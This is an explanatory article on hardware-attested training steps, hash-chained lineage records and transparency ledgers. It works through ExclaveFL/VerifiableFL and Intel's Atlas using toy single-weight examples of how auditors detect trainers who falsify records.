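# Hardware-Attested Training Steps and Ledger-Recorded Model Lineage: Prototypes and Adoption

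## How a training step is attested and recorded

In hardware-attested training, the processor that trains a machine-learning model also signs statements about what it computed. Outsiders can check the signatures without access to the machine. If each statement refers to the one before it, the statements together form the model's lineage, a record of the data, code and earlier model used to produce it. Some designs also publish the lineage, or a short digest of it, in a ledger, an append-only list that outsiders can inspect.

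Outsiders currently have almost no way to check how a company trained a model. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's model card for GPT-5, which describes filtering to reduce personal information in the training data. A customer who can only query the model cannot test that claim. Even where the code and data are public, a sceptic would have to repeat the whole training run, and the second model might still differ from the first because training is not fully deterministic. So people accept such claims on reputation. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation ran correctly without revealing anything else, and it needs no special hardware. But it is very slow. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 518 to 4,200 times the ordinary training time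 for logistic regression, one of the simplest models. Hardware signatures add far less overhead, and their main drawback is that people have to trust the hardware.

### What a training step changes

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, its weights. A training step updates those weights once, using one batch of data. The program runs the batch through the model, measures the error, and computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The procedure that turns gradients into updates is called the optimizer. It usually carries some numbers from step to step, such as a running average of past gradients, which are called the optimizer state.

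*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) represents the training step as a function, f(θ, s, d) = (θ′, s′), where θ is the weights, s is the optimizer state, d is the batch, and primes mark the updated values. These are the only inputs, provided the function also fixes settings such as the learning rate and any random numbers.

A model with a single weight w is enough to illustrate the rest of this section. Each batch is a single number x, and the gradient is w − x, so training pulls the weight towards the data. The optimizer state v starts at 0. At each step, the program replaces v with 0.5 × v + (w − x), then replaces w with w − 0.5 × v. The run below starts from w = 10 and uses batches 4, 3 and 2, in that order.

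| Step | Weight before | State before | Batch | State after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The trainer publishes the model w = 1.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A record can therefore hold 32 bytes in place of a terabyte of weights. Publishing the hash commits the trainer to the file without revealing it. If the data is small or guessable, however, an outsider can hash likely candidates and compare them with the published hash. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues mix a random value into the hash of the dataset.

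A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a text, and anyone with the public key can check that this key signed exactly this text. If even one character changes, the check fails. But a valid signature does not show that the text is true. A trainer who holds the private key can sign a false training history, so these designs put the key inside a chip where the trainer cannot reach it.

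### From the chip maker's key to a signed report

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can prove which code it loaded. Some TEEs protect a single program, while others, called confidential virtual machines, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are the usual examples of the second kind.

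The proof is an attestation, which *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes in terms from internet standards. The machine being checked, called the attester, hashes the code it has loaded to produce a measurement, adds details of its hardware and firmware, and signs all of it. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software measurements. The procedure depends on a root of trust, typically a secret that the manufacturer has fused into the chip.

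AMD and Intel attest virtual machines differently. On AMD's chips, a separate secure processor measures the virtual machine as it starts and produces a launch digest (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022, *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*). Early versions could attest only at launch, but with SEV-SNP the virtual machine can also request a signed report at any later time. With Intel's TDX, the processor first issues a report with an authentication code that only the same machine can check. A dedicated enclave, which is a small TEE, then checks that code and issues a signed "quote" that a verifier anywhere can check.

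Training happens mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed NVIDIA's procedure by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. The verifier receives five certificates, each a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or authority. These link the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate through the device's identity key and two intermediate authorities. The verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy, so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one. It then checks with NVIDIA's online service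 whether any certificate has been revoked before reading the report. The report can hold 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver.

Those measurements cover components such as the GPU's firmware and configuration, but they do not identify the training program. The program's hash has to come from the confidential virtual machine on the CPU. That virtual machine also controls the GPU, and Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises it undermines the GPU's protection too. A training run on GPUs therefore needs attestations from both the CPU and the GPU, and its auditor has to trust both manufacturers. The auditor must also assume that nobody has physically tampered with the chips, which is a large assumption when the trainer owns the machines. Gu and colleagues exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their analysis,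 and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude all physical attacks.

### Static and runtime attestation

A report signed at launch shows which program started. Guo and colleagues call this static attestation and stress that it is only weakly connected to the finished model. The launch measurement covers the training code but typically leaves out the dataset, which may not have arrived yet, and it is complete before the first training step runs. To tie the measurement to a given set of final weights, an auditor would have to rerun the attested job and check whether it produced the same weights.

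Runtime attestation narrows this gap. After a computation, the program inside the TEE hashes the input and output, places the hashes in the report's field for program data, and requests a single hardware signature that binds the code, input and output together.

Chantasantitam and colleagues still count such evidence as static, because the hardware measures only the starting state and passes on whatever hashes the program supplies later. An attacker who exploits a bug in a machine-learning library such as PyTorch could replace the weights in memory after the program has hashed them, and the chip would still sign the report. Their system, EVOLVE, rewrites the program so that a small monitor checks its indirect calls and every memory write that could reach the protected data. The monitor keeps a flag that drops from 1 to 0 at the first violation, and the hardware-signed report includes the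 flag. In tests on Intel TDX, where the models answered queries and did no training, this slowed requests by a factor of 1.07 for decision trees and 2.13 for small neural networks. The objection is sound and applies to every runtime record made without such a monitor, because an exploitable bug in the measured program could make the record false. Even so, a trainer who wants to cheat has to find such a bug, whereas under static attestation they could simply feed the approved program different data.

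### Three linked records

Suppose the single-weight model trains inside a TEE and the hardware signs one record per step. Record i is a signature over the hashes of the code, the weights before the step, the batch, the weights after the step, and record i − 1. The three records contain the following, where H is the hash function.

| Record | Code | Weights before | Batch | Weights after | Previous record |
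|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H(code) | H(10) | H(4) | H(7) | none |
| 2 | H(code) | H(7) | H(3) | H(3.5) | H(record 1) |
| 3 | H(code) | H(3.5) | H(2) | H(1) | H(record 2) |

The auditor checks that each signature traces back to the chip maker's root certificate and that the code hash belongs to the approved program. The weights recorded after each step must match those recorded before the next, each record must contain the correct hash of the previous record, and the final weights must match the published model. If the trainer also provides the data, the auditor hashes each batch and compares the result with the recorded hash.

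Suppose batch 2, the number 3, stands for a book the trainer had no right to use. After the run, the trainer wants to claim that the batch was 5. The simplest way to try this is to give the auditor a 5 and leave the records unchanged. The batch check then fails because H(5) does not match the H(3) in record 2.

If the trainer edits record 2 to contain H(5), the signature on record 2 fails, because the hardware signed a version containing H(3) and the trainer does not have the key to sign the new one. The link from record 3 also breaks, because record 3 contains the hash of the original record 2.

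A trainer could instead load the weight 7 and the old optimizer state back into the TEE and actually run step 2 with batch 5. The hardware would sign a genuine new record, but the state would become 0.5 × 6 + (7 − 5) = 5 and the weight 7 − 2.5 = 4.5. Record 3 starts from 3.5, so its starting weight no longer matches, and its hash of the previous record is also wrong. Running step 3 again fixes both faults but ends at w = 2, while the published model has w = 1, so the only check that still fails is the comparison with the published weights.

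The five-hash record does not include the optimizer state, v. The trainer could therefore reset v from 6 to 0 between steps 1 and 2, and step 2 would change the weight from 7 to 5 instead of 3.5, while every hash and signature remained valid. Liu and Sharma list swapping the optimizer state among the few possible ways to get an invalid update into their records. They therefore commit to both the weights and the optimizer state before and after every step, and check that both carry over unchanged from one step to the next.

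### What a ledger adds

The trainer who repeated steps 2 and 3 could have done so before anyone saw the model, then deleted the old records, published w = 2 and presented the new chain. That chain would pass every check because it is a true account of the new model, and nobody could tell that an earlier chain had existed. A hash chain fixes the order of its own records, since record 3 cannot exist before the record whose hash it contains. But the trainer can replace the whole chain undetected until somebody else has a copy of its latest hash, which a ledger gives to everyone.

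Most ledgers store their entries in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top value, the root, commits to all the entries below. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the specification of a public log for the certificates that identify websites, work through a tree with seven entries:

```
                root
              /      \
            k          l
          /   \       /  \
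        g      h     i    j
       / \    / \   / \   |
      a   b  c   d e   f  |
      |   |  |   | |   |  |
      1   2  3   4 5   6  7
```

Values a to f and j are the hashes of the entries, and each value higher up is the hash of the two below it. To prove that entry 4 is in the tree, the log supplies c, g and l, which form an inclusion proof. The verifier hashes entry 4 to get d, combines c with d to get h, then g with h to get k, then k with l, and compares the result with the published root. The proof grows very slowly with the number of entries. For a million entries, it contains at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The specification also prefixes entries and inner values with different bytes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off an inner value as an entry.

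A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. The tree's root was k when it had four entries. Given l, anyone who kept k can compute the new root and confirm that the first four entries are still there, unaltered and in the same order. transparency.dev's *Verifying Evolution of Logs vs Maps* explains that if a client holds two signed roots and no such proof connects them, the pair is evidence that entries were edited, removed or reordered, and the operator cannot disown it.

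A trainer can use the same structure to batch records, putting a thousand step records into a private Merkle tree and publishing only its root to the ledger. The trainer can later prove that any one record was included with ten hashes, while keeping the others private. But batching delays the commitment, and until the root is published, the trainer can still discard those thousand steps and redo them.

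A transparency log is a ledger of this kind, usually with a single operator. Model-lineage projects are most likely to encounter Rekor, the log of the software-signing project Sigstore. The main weakness of such a log is that its operator can show one history to the regulator and another to the public, each internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log could evade their checks in this way and that users must therefore treat it as a trusted third party. The common remedy is to have independent witnesses fetch the root and co-sign it. Under the rules in the blog post *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, a client accepts an entry only if it comes with an inclusion proof and a root signed by both Rekor and some witnesses, and no witness has returned a different root. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announcement lists witnessing among the features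 built into the new version.

Several parties maintain a blockchain jointly, so nobody has to trust a single operator. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, includes blockchains among the protections against such split views. *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs*, by Hinds and Torres-Arias, explains why Sigstore did not use one. Public chains require tokens and fees, every user has to guard a private key, and anyone with a majority of the tokens or the computing power could take over the list. Chains restricted to approved members avoid the fees, but in their view the access controls often cancel the decentralisation. Hinds and Torres-Arias are not neutral, since they were writing on Sigstore's own blog, but they concede that distribution is a clear advantage. For training records, the case for a blockchain still looks weak, because a laboratory, its competitors and a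 regulator could each act as a witness to one log, and nobody would have to pay per entry.

Either kind of ledger puts the signatures in a public order, so the second version of step 2 appears after the first, and both list record 1 as their predecessor. Anyone who saved an earlier root can detect a later deletion. A ledger may also timestamp the signatures. A log built to Laurie and colleagues' specification returns a signed timestamp for each entry it accepts. The new Rekor apparently does not. Sigstore's developers wrote in a GitHub issue that they had removed timestamps from the log, so clients need a separate timestamping service.

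All this depends on the records reaching the ledger. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, a documentation page, describes Rekor's purpose as making it impossible to produce a signature and then hide it. That works if users reject signatures that are missing from the log, as the designers of the website-certificate logs hoped browsers would do with unlogged certificates. A chip can sign training records without anyone logging them, and a trainer loses nothing by keeping the records off the ledger unless a customer or regulator refuses models without logged records.

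### Three questions for any system

The systems built so far differ widely, so it helps to compare them by what they attest, how often they attest it, who signs, and where the record is kept.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a single set of claims for a whole training run. The claims cover the versions of the data, code and software environment; hashed summaries of the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) and of the hardware; and the start and end times. All of them are bound to the hash of the finished model. Guo and colleagues record more detail in federated learning, where several data holders train a shared model in rounds and send their updates to a central party. Their hardware signs a record for each operation in a round, and one round can contain many training steps. Liu and Sharma record every step. An auditor with a coarser record has to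 rely more on the code hash alone to establish what happened between recorded points.

*PAL*M* (2026) sets a general requirement that only the attestation mechanism may have access to the signing key. A key held by a chip's security processor meets this requirement as long as the chip resists attack. Liu and Sharma's working implementation keeps its keys in deliberately obscured software on the trainer's own machine, and they call it an engineering assumption that the trainer cannot forge the software's behaviour. The claims in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* are signed through Sigstore. These signatures identify the publisher but do not by themselves involve a trusted chip.

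The record may be stored on the trainer's disk, with a storage service, or in a transparency log or blockchain. Guo and colleagues use a storage service that nobody needs to trust, because altering a record invalidates its signature and withholding one breaks the hash chain between the records before and after it. These checks expose tampering within a run but do not reveal that an entire run is missing. No published system is known to combine hardware signatures, a record for every gradient step and a public ledger.

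### What a valid chain leaves open

Guo and colleagues define their signed record as an "existence proof" that the stated code turned the stated inputs into the stated outputs at least once, which is the most that any design of this type can prove.

The training record does not assess the quality of the data. A poisoned dataset has a hash like any other, and Guo and colleagues do not aim to detect poisoning before training. They can record that a filter ran over the data before training began, but this does not show how much the filter missed.

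The chain also does not cover training that took place elsewhere. In the example, record 1 begins at w = 10, and nothing shows where the 10 came from. It could be a random starting value or the result of unrecorded training on data that the trainer claims not to have used. Liu and Sharma close this gap by giving the verifier the complete starting state. Further training after the last record is easier to detect, since the published weights would no longer match the chain. A separate model trained on other chips would not appear in these records at all. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, therefore combines proof of a run's details with two other measures. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights they hold for inspectors to retrieve, and authorities would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody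 could gather a large stock of untracked hardware.

"At least once" also means that the trainer may have run the same job many times. A company could train fifty models with different random seeds, all fully attested, and publish only the one that happens to score best on a safety test, along with its valid chain. Nobody outside the company would know about the other forty-nine, whose chains would be just as valid. Requiring a ledger entry for every run before its first step would expose the selection, but only for runs on chips that somebody is tracking.

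## VerifiableFL: a signed record for each operation in a training round

Guo and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft designed their system for federated learning, where participants must check on each other as well as satisfy outsiders. They called it ExclaveFL in December 2024, VerifiableFL in a February 2026 revision, and ExclaveFL again in the version for the ACM Symposium on Cloud Computing in November 2026. The 2024 design put the signed records, one for each operation in a training round, in a public transparency ledger, but the current design keeps them in an ordinary storage service.

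### Training in rounds

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model while each keeps its own data. In every round, a model provider sends the current global model to the data providers. Each trains it on local data and sends back the change in its weights. The model provider averages the changes and applies the result to the global model. Hospitals could use this method to train a model on all their patients' records, and competing banks could train a fraud detector without exchanging transactions. Google uses it for its phone keyboards.

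The changes can leak information about the data used to compute them, so data providers often add random noise to the changes before sending them. This technique, called differential privacy, limits how much any one person's record can affect what the others receive.

In an example with two hospitals, the single-weight model starts the round at 10. Hospital A trains on the batches 4, 3 and 2, which bring the weight to 1 as before, a change of −9. Hospital B trains on 6, 5 and 3 and ends at 3, a change of −7. Each hospital adds noise to its change before sending it, so A sends −8.5 and B sends −7.3. The average is −7.9, so the next round starts at 2.1.

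Either hospital could depart from the agreed procedure without the other noticing. It might train on only part of its data to save money, skip a filter by accident, or leave out the noise so that its own data has more influence. The model provider could drop one hospital's contributions, or send the two hospitals different models to learn something about their patients. Testing the finished model is a poor substitute for monitoring the training. *SoK* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiable federated learning, cites a theoretical result that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that no efficient test can find.

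### The trouble with secrets

Several earlier systems ran each participant's software inside a TEE. Guo and colleagues think TEEs are unsuitable for this. They pointed out in 2024 that a hospital can swap its dataset between rounds without changing the launch-time attestation. TEEs also rely on keeping secrets from the machine's operator, and in federated learning the operator is one of the parties that might cheat.

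In a typical design, the software in hospital A's TEE creates a key for an encrypted connection, and the hardware attests that this key belongs to the approved program. The model provider then trusts whatever arrives over that connection. If the hospital can extract the key, it can send any update from any computer. It might extract the key through a side channel, by inferring it from physical traces of the computation such as memory access patterns or power use. Researchers have published many such attacks on TEEs, and a hospital that keeps the machine on its own premises can take as long as it needs to carry one out.

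The attestation keys have a similar problem. Intel's design keeps the signing key in an enclave on the main processor, and anyone who extracted it could sign false attestations. AMD's design keeps the root key in a separate security processor, but each virtual machine stores keys in its memory for communicating with that processor. An attacker who obtained one of those keys could pose as the virtual machine and get genuine signatures on invented hashes.

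Guo and colleagues also argued in 2024 that running a whole federated-learning framework inside one TEE requires an auditor to trust too much software. They counted three critical vulnerabilities in two years in NVFlare, the NVIDIA framework they built their own system on.

The objection to keeping secrets in the TEE is strongest in federated learning, where secrecy adds little because the data never leaves the hospital and the noise protects what the hospital sends out. Secrecy would also add little for a company training on its own machines, since the company already knows its own weights. A company that rents its machines may still want to hide the weights from the machines' owner, and would need some other protection to do so.

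### The exclave

An exclave is an execution environment that protects only integrity, so its operator can read everything inside it but cannot change anything. The only secret is the key that signs attestations, which stays in a separate security processor where no software can access it. A hospital that reads all of the exclave's memory therefore finds nothing there that would let it forge a record.

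Guo and colleagues would replace the communication keys in the virtual machine's memory with a protected page that only the virtual machine and the security processor can access. They expect the change to be small because AMD's SEV-SNP already uses a page with nearly the same protection to deliver secrets at launch. But they could not modify AMD's firmware.

Their prototype instead uses a virtual TPM, which is software that does the job of a TPM chip by storing measurements and signing them. It runs inside the confidential virtual machine at the highest privilege level, while the training code runs at a lower one. The security processor endorses the virtual TPM's signing key when the machine starts. Guo and colleagues describe the resulting guarantees as slightly weaker, but by their own argument the difference seems larger, because the key sits on the main processor and shares caches with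 software that the attacker controls. The prototype therefore reintroduces the exposed key that exclaves are meant to remove. The experiments give a fair idea of the overhead exclaves would add, but nobody has yet run the secure version that uses them.

GPUs would need changes too, because Guo and colleagues' 2024 design requires TDISP, a standard under which only hardware manages the keys that encrypt traffic between the processor and the GPU. They ran their experiments on H100s in NVIDIA's existing confidential mode.

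Removing the secrets does not protect against flaws that let an attacker change the computation. One published attack, WeSee, allowed a malicious host to inject code into an SEV-SNP virtual machine, and the chip would then have signed records of whatever that code did. Guo and colleagues argue that such flaws appear rarer than leaks and easier to fix, and WeSee did lead to a fix in the Linux kernel. That seems reasonable, but an auditor cannot tell which old records date from before a flaw was known unless something else establishes when the hardware signed them.

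### What each record contains

Guo and colleagues call the runtime attestation of one operation an exclave data record. Alongside the code measurement, it covers a list of hashed inputs and outputs, each with a name such as model weights or training data. The two hospitals' round produces six:

| Record | Operation | Hashed inputs | Hashed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Training at hospital A | global weight 10, dataset A | change −9 |
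| A2 | Noise at hospital A | change −9 | change −8.5 |
| B1 | Training at hospital B | global weight 10, dataset B | change −7 |
| B2 | Noise at hospital B | change −7 | change −7.3 |
| M1 | Averaging at the model provider | changes −8.5 and −7.3 | average −7.9 |
| M2 | Model update at the model provider | global weight 10, average −7.9 | global weight 2.1 |

Each operation runs in its own exclave. NVFlare passes data between them from outside, so the auditor need not trust it.

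A dataset can be too large to hash again in every round, so the hospital packages it as a disk image with a Merkle tree over its blocks. The exclave checks each block against the tree when reading it, and the record contains the tree's root mixed with a random value. If the hospital alters a block, the check fails. The hospital can build a new tree for an altered dataset, but the next training record will then contain a different root.

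None of the six records contains Hospital A's intermediate weights, 7 and 3.5. In the prototype's largest experiment, training took 8,659 seconds over ten rounds, so a single training record covered more than 14 minutes of work on average. The code measurement is the auditor's only evidence of what happened during those minutes. If the approved program is supposed to use every batch once, the auditor has to assume that it did. Checking the work by repeating it would require rerunning all of a hospital's training for that round.

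### Building the graph

The auditor, who may be a participant, a customer or a regulator, collects the records and connects them into a graph. Guo and colleagues treat each record as a triple (in, code, out), where in and out are sets of hashes. The auditor first discards any record whose signature fails. Record y then gets a link to record x whenever

in(y) ∩ out(x) ≠ ∅,

that is, whenever something that went into y had come out of x. In the example, M1 links to A2 because both contain the hash of −8.5. M2 links to M1, and the training records of the next round link to M2 through the hash of 2.1. By following the links backwards from the published model, the auditor reaches every operation and dataset that contributed to it.

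Some kinds of cheating are visible in the records. If a hospital changes its training program, the program's code measurement will not be on the approved list. If somebody alters an update on its way to the model provider, the update's hash will not match any earlier output, so the link between the records will be missing. The auditor can also check that training used a dataset filtered to remove personal information or abusive text. The filter runs in an exclave and its record contains the hash of the cleaned dataset, so the auditor doesn't need to see the data before or after filtering.

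### Hospital A skips the noise

Now suppose hospital A wants its data to count for more and sends −9 straight to the model provider. The average becomes −8.15 and the new global weight 1.85. The averaging program is the approved one and knows nothing about where its inputs came from, so it produces a valid record with the hashes of −9 and −7.3. Every signature is good and every program is on the list. There is no missing link either, because −9 really did come out of record A1. But the graph has a different shape:

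```
Agreed procedure:

train A --> noise A --+
                      +--> average --> update
train B --> noise B --+

Hospital A skips the noise:

train A --------------+
                      +--> average --> update
train B --> noise B --+
```

The auditor compares the graph with the agreed job and finds that one path from training to averaging skips the noise program. Hospital A could not hide this by running the noise program and discarding its output. That would create a genuine record A2, but the averaging record would still contain the hash of −9 and link to A1 rather than A2.

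Other shortcuts change the shape. A hospital that resubmits last month's update instead of training again creates a link that skips back over several rounds. If the model provider leaves out hospital B, the averaging record has only one input. This case is harder to judge, because participants in federated learning sometimes drop out. An unused record B2 would show that hospital B had produced an update, but not whether the model provider ignored it or never received it. The auditor also needs a description of the intended job from another source, since the records contain only what happened.

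A cleverer hospital could cheat because a record proves only that its operation took place at least once. The hospital could run the approved noise program a hundred times on −9, look at the results, which an exclave does not hide, and send the one closest to −9. The graph would still have the right shape. The hospital has no reason to hand over the other ninety-nine valid records, and no other record refers to them. The published design does not appear to prevent this. Deriving the noise from a number fixed in advance would prevent it, because repeating the program would give the same result.

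These claims about what an auditor would find are supported only by argument. The experiments in the current version measure performance, and none tests whether an auditor would catch a participant who is trying to cheat.

### What the prototype cost

Guo and colleagues tested VerifiableFL with six models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using one server, four data providers and ten rounds per job. The two language models trained on confidential virtual machines with one NVIDIA H100 each, and the other four trained on CPUs. They compared VerifiableFL's training speed with unprotected NVFlare's. They also ran NVFlare with each participant inside one confidential virtual machine, with the same protected storage but without separate exclaves or a record for each operation.

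| Model | Size | Slowdown with confidential virtual machines alone | Slowdown with ExclaveFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 (text) | 82 million parameters | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-2 (text) | 124 million parameters | about 4% | under 10% |
| MobileBERT (finding disease names in text) | 25 million parameters | 4% | 5% |
| BERT (finding disease names in text) | 110 million parameters | 4% | 8% |
| VGG9 (images) | 9 layers | 4% | 9% |
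| LeNet (images) | 5 layers | 7% | 11% |

Compared with confidential virtual machines alone, the separate exclaves and their records added four to six percentage points of overhead for five of the six models and one point for MobileBERT.

Signing accounts for very little of this. Creating and signing a report with the virtual TPM took 4 milliseconds, and fetching one from AMD's security processor took under 7. Each data provider and the model provider produce two records per round, for a total of ten per round and a hundred over the whole job. Signing them takes less than half a second in a job of more than three hours. Hashing takes longer because it depends on the amount of data. The prototype took 687 milliseconds to hash 1 GB. GPT-2's weights take up about half a gigabyte if each takes four bytes, so an exclave would need roughly a third of a second each time it hashes the model.

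Moving the model between machines added far more time. The GPT-2 job took 10,721 seconds unprotected and 11,897 with ExclaveFL. Of the 1,176 extra seconds, the framework spent 697 on communication and coordination, while the training itself accounted for 272. Each operation has its own virtual machine, so the framework has to package the model, send it across the network and unpack it several times a round. With four data providers and one server, the job used 15 confidential virtual machines, compared with five ordinary ones for the unprotected version. The slowdowns in the table do not include the cost of renting the extra machines.

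The smallest model, LeNet, best shows what happens when operations are short. In 2024, Guo and colleagues reported that it trained 29% slower with ExclaveFL, because each round included so little training that fixed overhead took up a large share of the time. The current figure is 11%, but they now copy the image dataset four times before dividing it up. This gives each round more training and probably explains much of the improvement. A system that wrote a record like this after every training step would resemble the 2024 experiment more than the current one.

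Sequential reads from protected storage were 62% slower than from an ordinary disk, and each read took 2.7 times as long. The test compared a confidential virtual machine with the protected disk to an ordinary one without it, so these figures include some overhead from the confidential machine as well as the Merkle checks. The slow reads had little effect in these experiments because computation took up most of the time. Training that spends more of its time reading data would be slowed more.

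Guo and colleagues also used a small classifier to find and remove abusive content from each data provider's text before training. This took 257 seconds per provider, or about 2% of the GPT-2 job.

Auditing took little computation. An ordinary four-core virtual machine checked all the signatures and built the graph for 100 data providers and 1,000 rounds in 19 seconds, and the records took up 162 MB. The records were synthetic, which is adequate for timing the software. The 19 seconds do not include checking that each exclave's signing key has a valid endorsement, which the auditor does once per exclave.

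This overhead is low for verifiable training. Rizzini and colleagues reviewed systems based on zero-knowledge proofs and on TEEs, and concluded that verifiable training still has high overhead and rarely scales to modern models. ExclaveFL largely avoids the high overhead. However, its largest model had 124 million parameters and each participant used a single GPU, so the experiments do not show whether it scales to training in which thousands of GPUs exchange data within every step.

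### From a public ledger to a storage service

In the 2024 design, each participant put the hardware's attestation in a statement that also contained the participant's identity, an identifier for the model, the hashes of the inputs and outputs, and the chip maker's certificates. The participant signed the statement with a long-term key and registered it in a public append-only ledger. Guo and colleagues intended anyone with a copy of the ledger to be able to rebuild the graph and hold the participants responsible.

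The current version sends only the hardware-signed records to the storage service. The service cannot forge a record, and withholding one leaves a gap in the graph. This works nearly as well as the ledger for an auditor tracing the history of a finished model they hold. The auditor starts from the model's hash and follows the links back, and the service cannot supply a false history that ends at the same hash.

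The ledger also tied every operation to a named organisation. An exclave data record identifies the code and carries a signature that can be traced to a chip, but in a cloud the chip belongs to the cloud company. If the record shows an unapproved program, hospital A can claim that somebody else ran it, which is much harder to do if hospital A has signed the statement itself.

The records also no longer include the model identifier. Rizzini and colleagues require evidence to identify its round and training run so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere. ExclaveFL's links mostly achieve this because each round starts from a different global model. But two jobs that start from the same model have the same starting hash, so a hospital could submit its first-round update and records from the first job to the second. The harm would be small because the computation did take place, but the hospital would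 be claiming credit for work it had not repeated.

Deletion is a more serious problem. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the evidence will be available. If the storage service loses all the records, or its operator deliberately deletes them, the audit cannot happen and nobody can prove what the records contained. Copies of a public ledger would survive, including the entries for any runs that the participants would prefer to erase. Rizzini and colleagues allow the history of a federated run to be stored in a blockchain, a members-only ledger or any authenticated log, but their model requires it to be append-only, and a storage service that can drop records does not meet that requirement.

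The storage service may still be preferable to a public ledger. A public ledger would show which hospitals were working together, when they trained and how often their datasets changed, and some hospitals might refuse to take part because of this. A job with 100 data providers and 1,000 rounds would also add over 200,000 records to the ledger if each provider trains and adds noise in every round, and the 2024 experiments did not measure the cost of registering them.

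A compromise would be to keep the records in the storage service and publish one Merkle root per round, signed by every participant. The same job would then need 1,000 ledger entries. Outsiders could see that the run existed, and anyone who had kept a copy of the records could prove that it matched the originals. The signatures would restore the participants' names, but publishing them would also reveal who was working together.

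## Atlas: attested pipeline stages in a transparency log

Intel Labs presented Atlas in 2025. It keeps a transparency log, which VerifiableFL gave up, but records training in less detail. As designed, each hardware-backed signature covers a whole operation in a machine-learning pipeline, such as cleaning a dataset or fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further on new data), so Atlas does not record each training step individually.

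Atlas is intended for organisations that download a model from a public hub or pay somebody else to train one. In *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller warn these organisations about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data to plant a backdoor or skew the model's decisions.

### One fine-tuning job

Suppose a company hires a cloud provider to fine-tune the single-weight model. The base model, downloaded from a hub, has a weight of 10, and the company's raw data is 4, 3, 90 and 2. The provider removes the 90 as an obvious error, then fine-tunes on 4, 3 and 2, which changes the weight to 1.

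A program called the attestation client tracks the job. In the prototype, most of the client runs as a sidecar, a helper in its own container next to the main program. The pipeline runs under Kubeflow, an open-source system for managing machine-learning jobs, and the sidecar reads Kubeflow's record of the files each job used and produced. This let the Intel researchers add Atlas without significantly changing the pipelines.

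Before fine-tuning starts, the client hashes the base model and the cleaned data and asks a verification service to compare the hashes with "golden values", which the producers of the model and data have logged as correct. The client also checks the machine's hardware, firmware and software. Training then runs inside a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX, while the client records the hyperparameters, the configuration and changes to the weights.

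When the operation ends, the sidecar writes this information into a C2PA manifest. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for giving photographs, videos and other media a signed history, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same framework to datasets, software and models. The Intel researchers found little software that could produce such manifests for models, so they wrote a library of about 2,300 lines. The client adds the TDX attestation to the manifest and signs everything with a key generated inside the TEE. The researchers call the result a transformation attestation.

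The client then submits it to a modified version of Rekor, which Sigstore designed for developers to extend to new kinds of manifest. Intel's version checks the C2PA signature and the attestation measurements before accepting an entry.

### From the deployed model back to its data

Each transformation attestation contains the hashes of the attestations for its inputs. If the provider also compresses the model before delivery, the job produces three:

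| Attestation | Operation | Hashed inputs | Hashed output | Earlier attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Cleaning | raw data 4, 3, 90, 2 | clean data 4, 3, 2 | none |
| F | Fine-tuning | weight 10, clean data 4, 3, 2 | weight 1 | H(C) |
| D | Compression | weight 1 | compressed model | H(F) |

The company hashes the compressed model it received and finds attestation D in the log. It checks who signed D, whether the hash matches the golden value, and whether the hardware evidence fits the operation D describes. D contains H(F), so the company fetches F, confirms that F's hash matches, and repeats the checks. F leads to C in the same way, and C contains the hash of the raw data. The company's policy determines how far back it checks.

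VerifiableFL's auditor links two records when the output of one matches the input of the other. If the provider had cleaned the data twice with different filters and got the same result, the auditor would link both cleaning records to the fine-tuning record. Atlas's links are more specific because F identifies the cleaning record that the provider used.

The base model has no attestation in this example, so the trail ends at the weight 10. The golden value can show that the base model is the one its publisher released, but not how the publisher trained it.

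A log that covers years of retraining can become slow to search. Atlas can keep a separate Merkle tree for each pipeline or each round of retraining, and include the root of the previous tree in the root of the next. A verifier can then follow a model across several rounds without searching a single large tree. Whoever runs the log chooses between a few large trees and many small ones.

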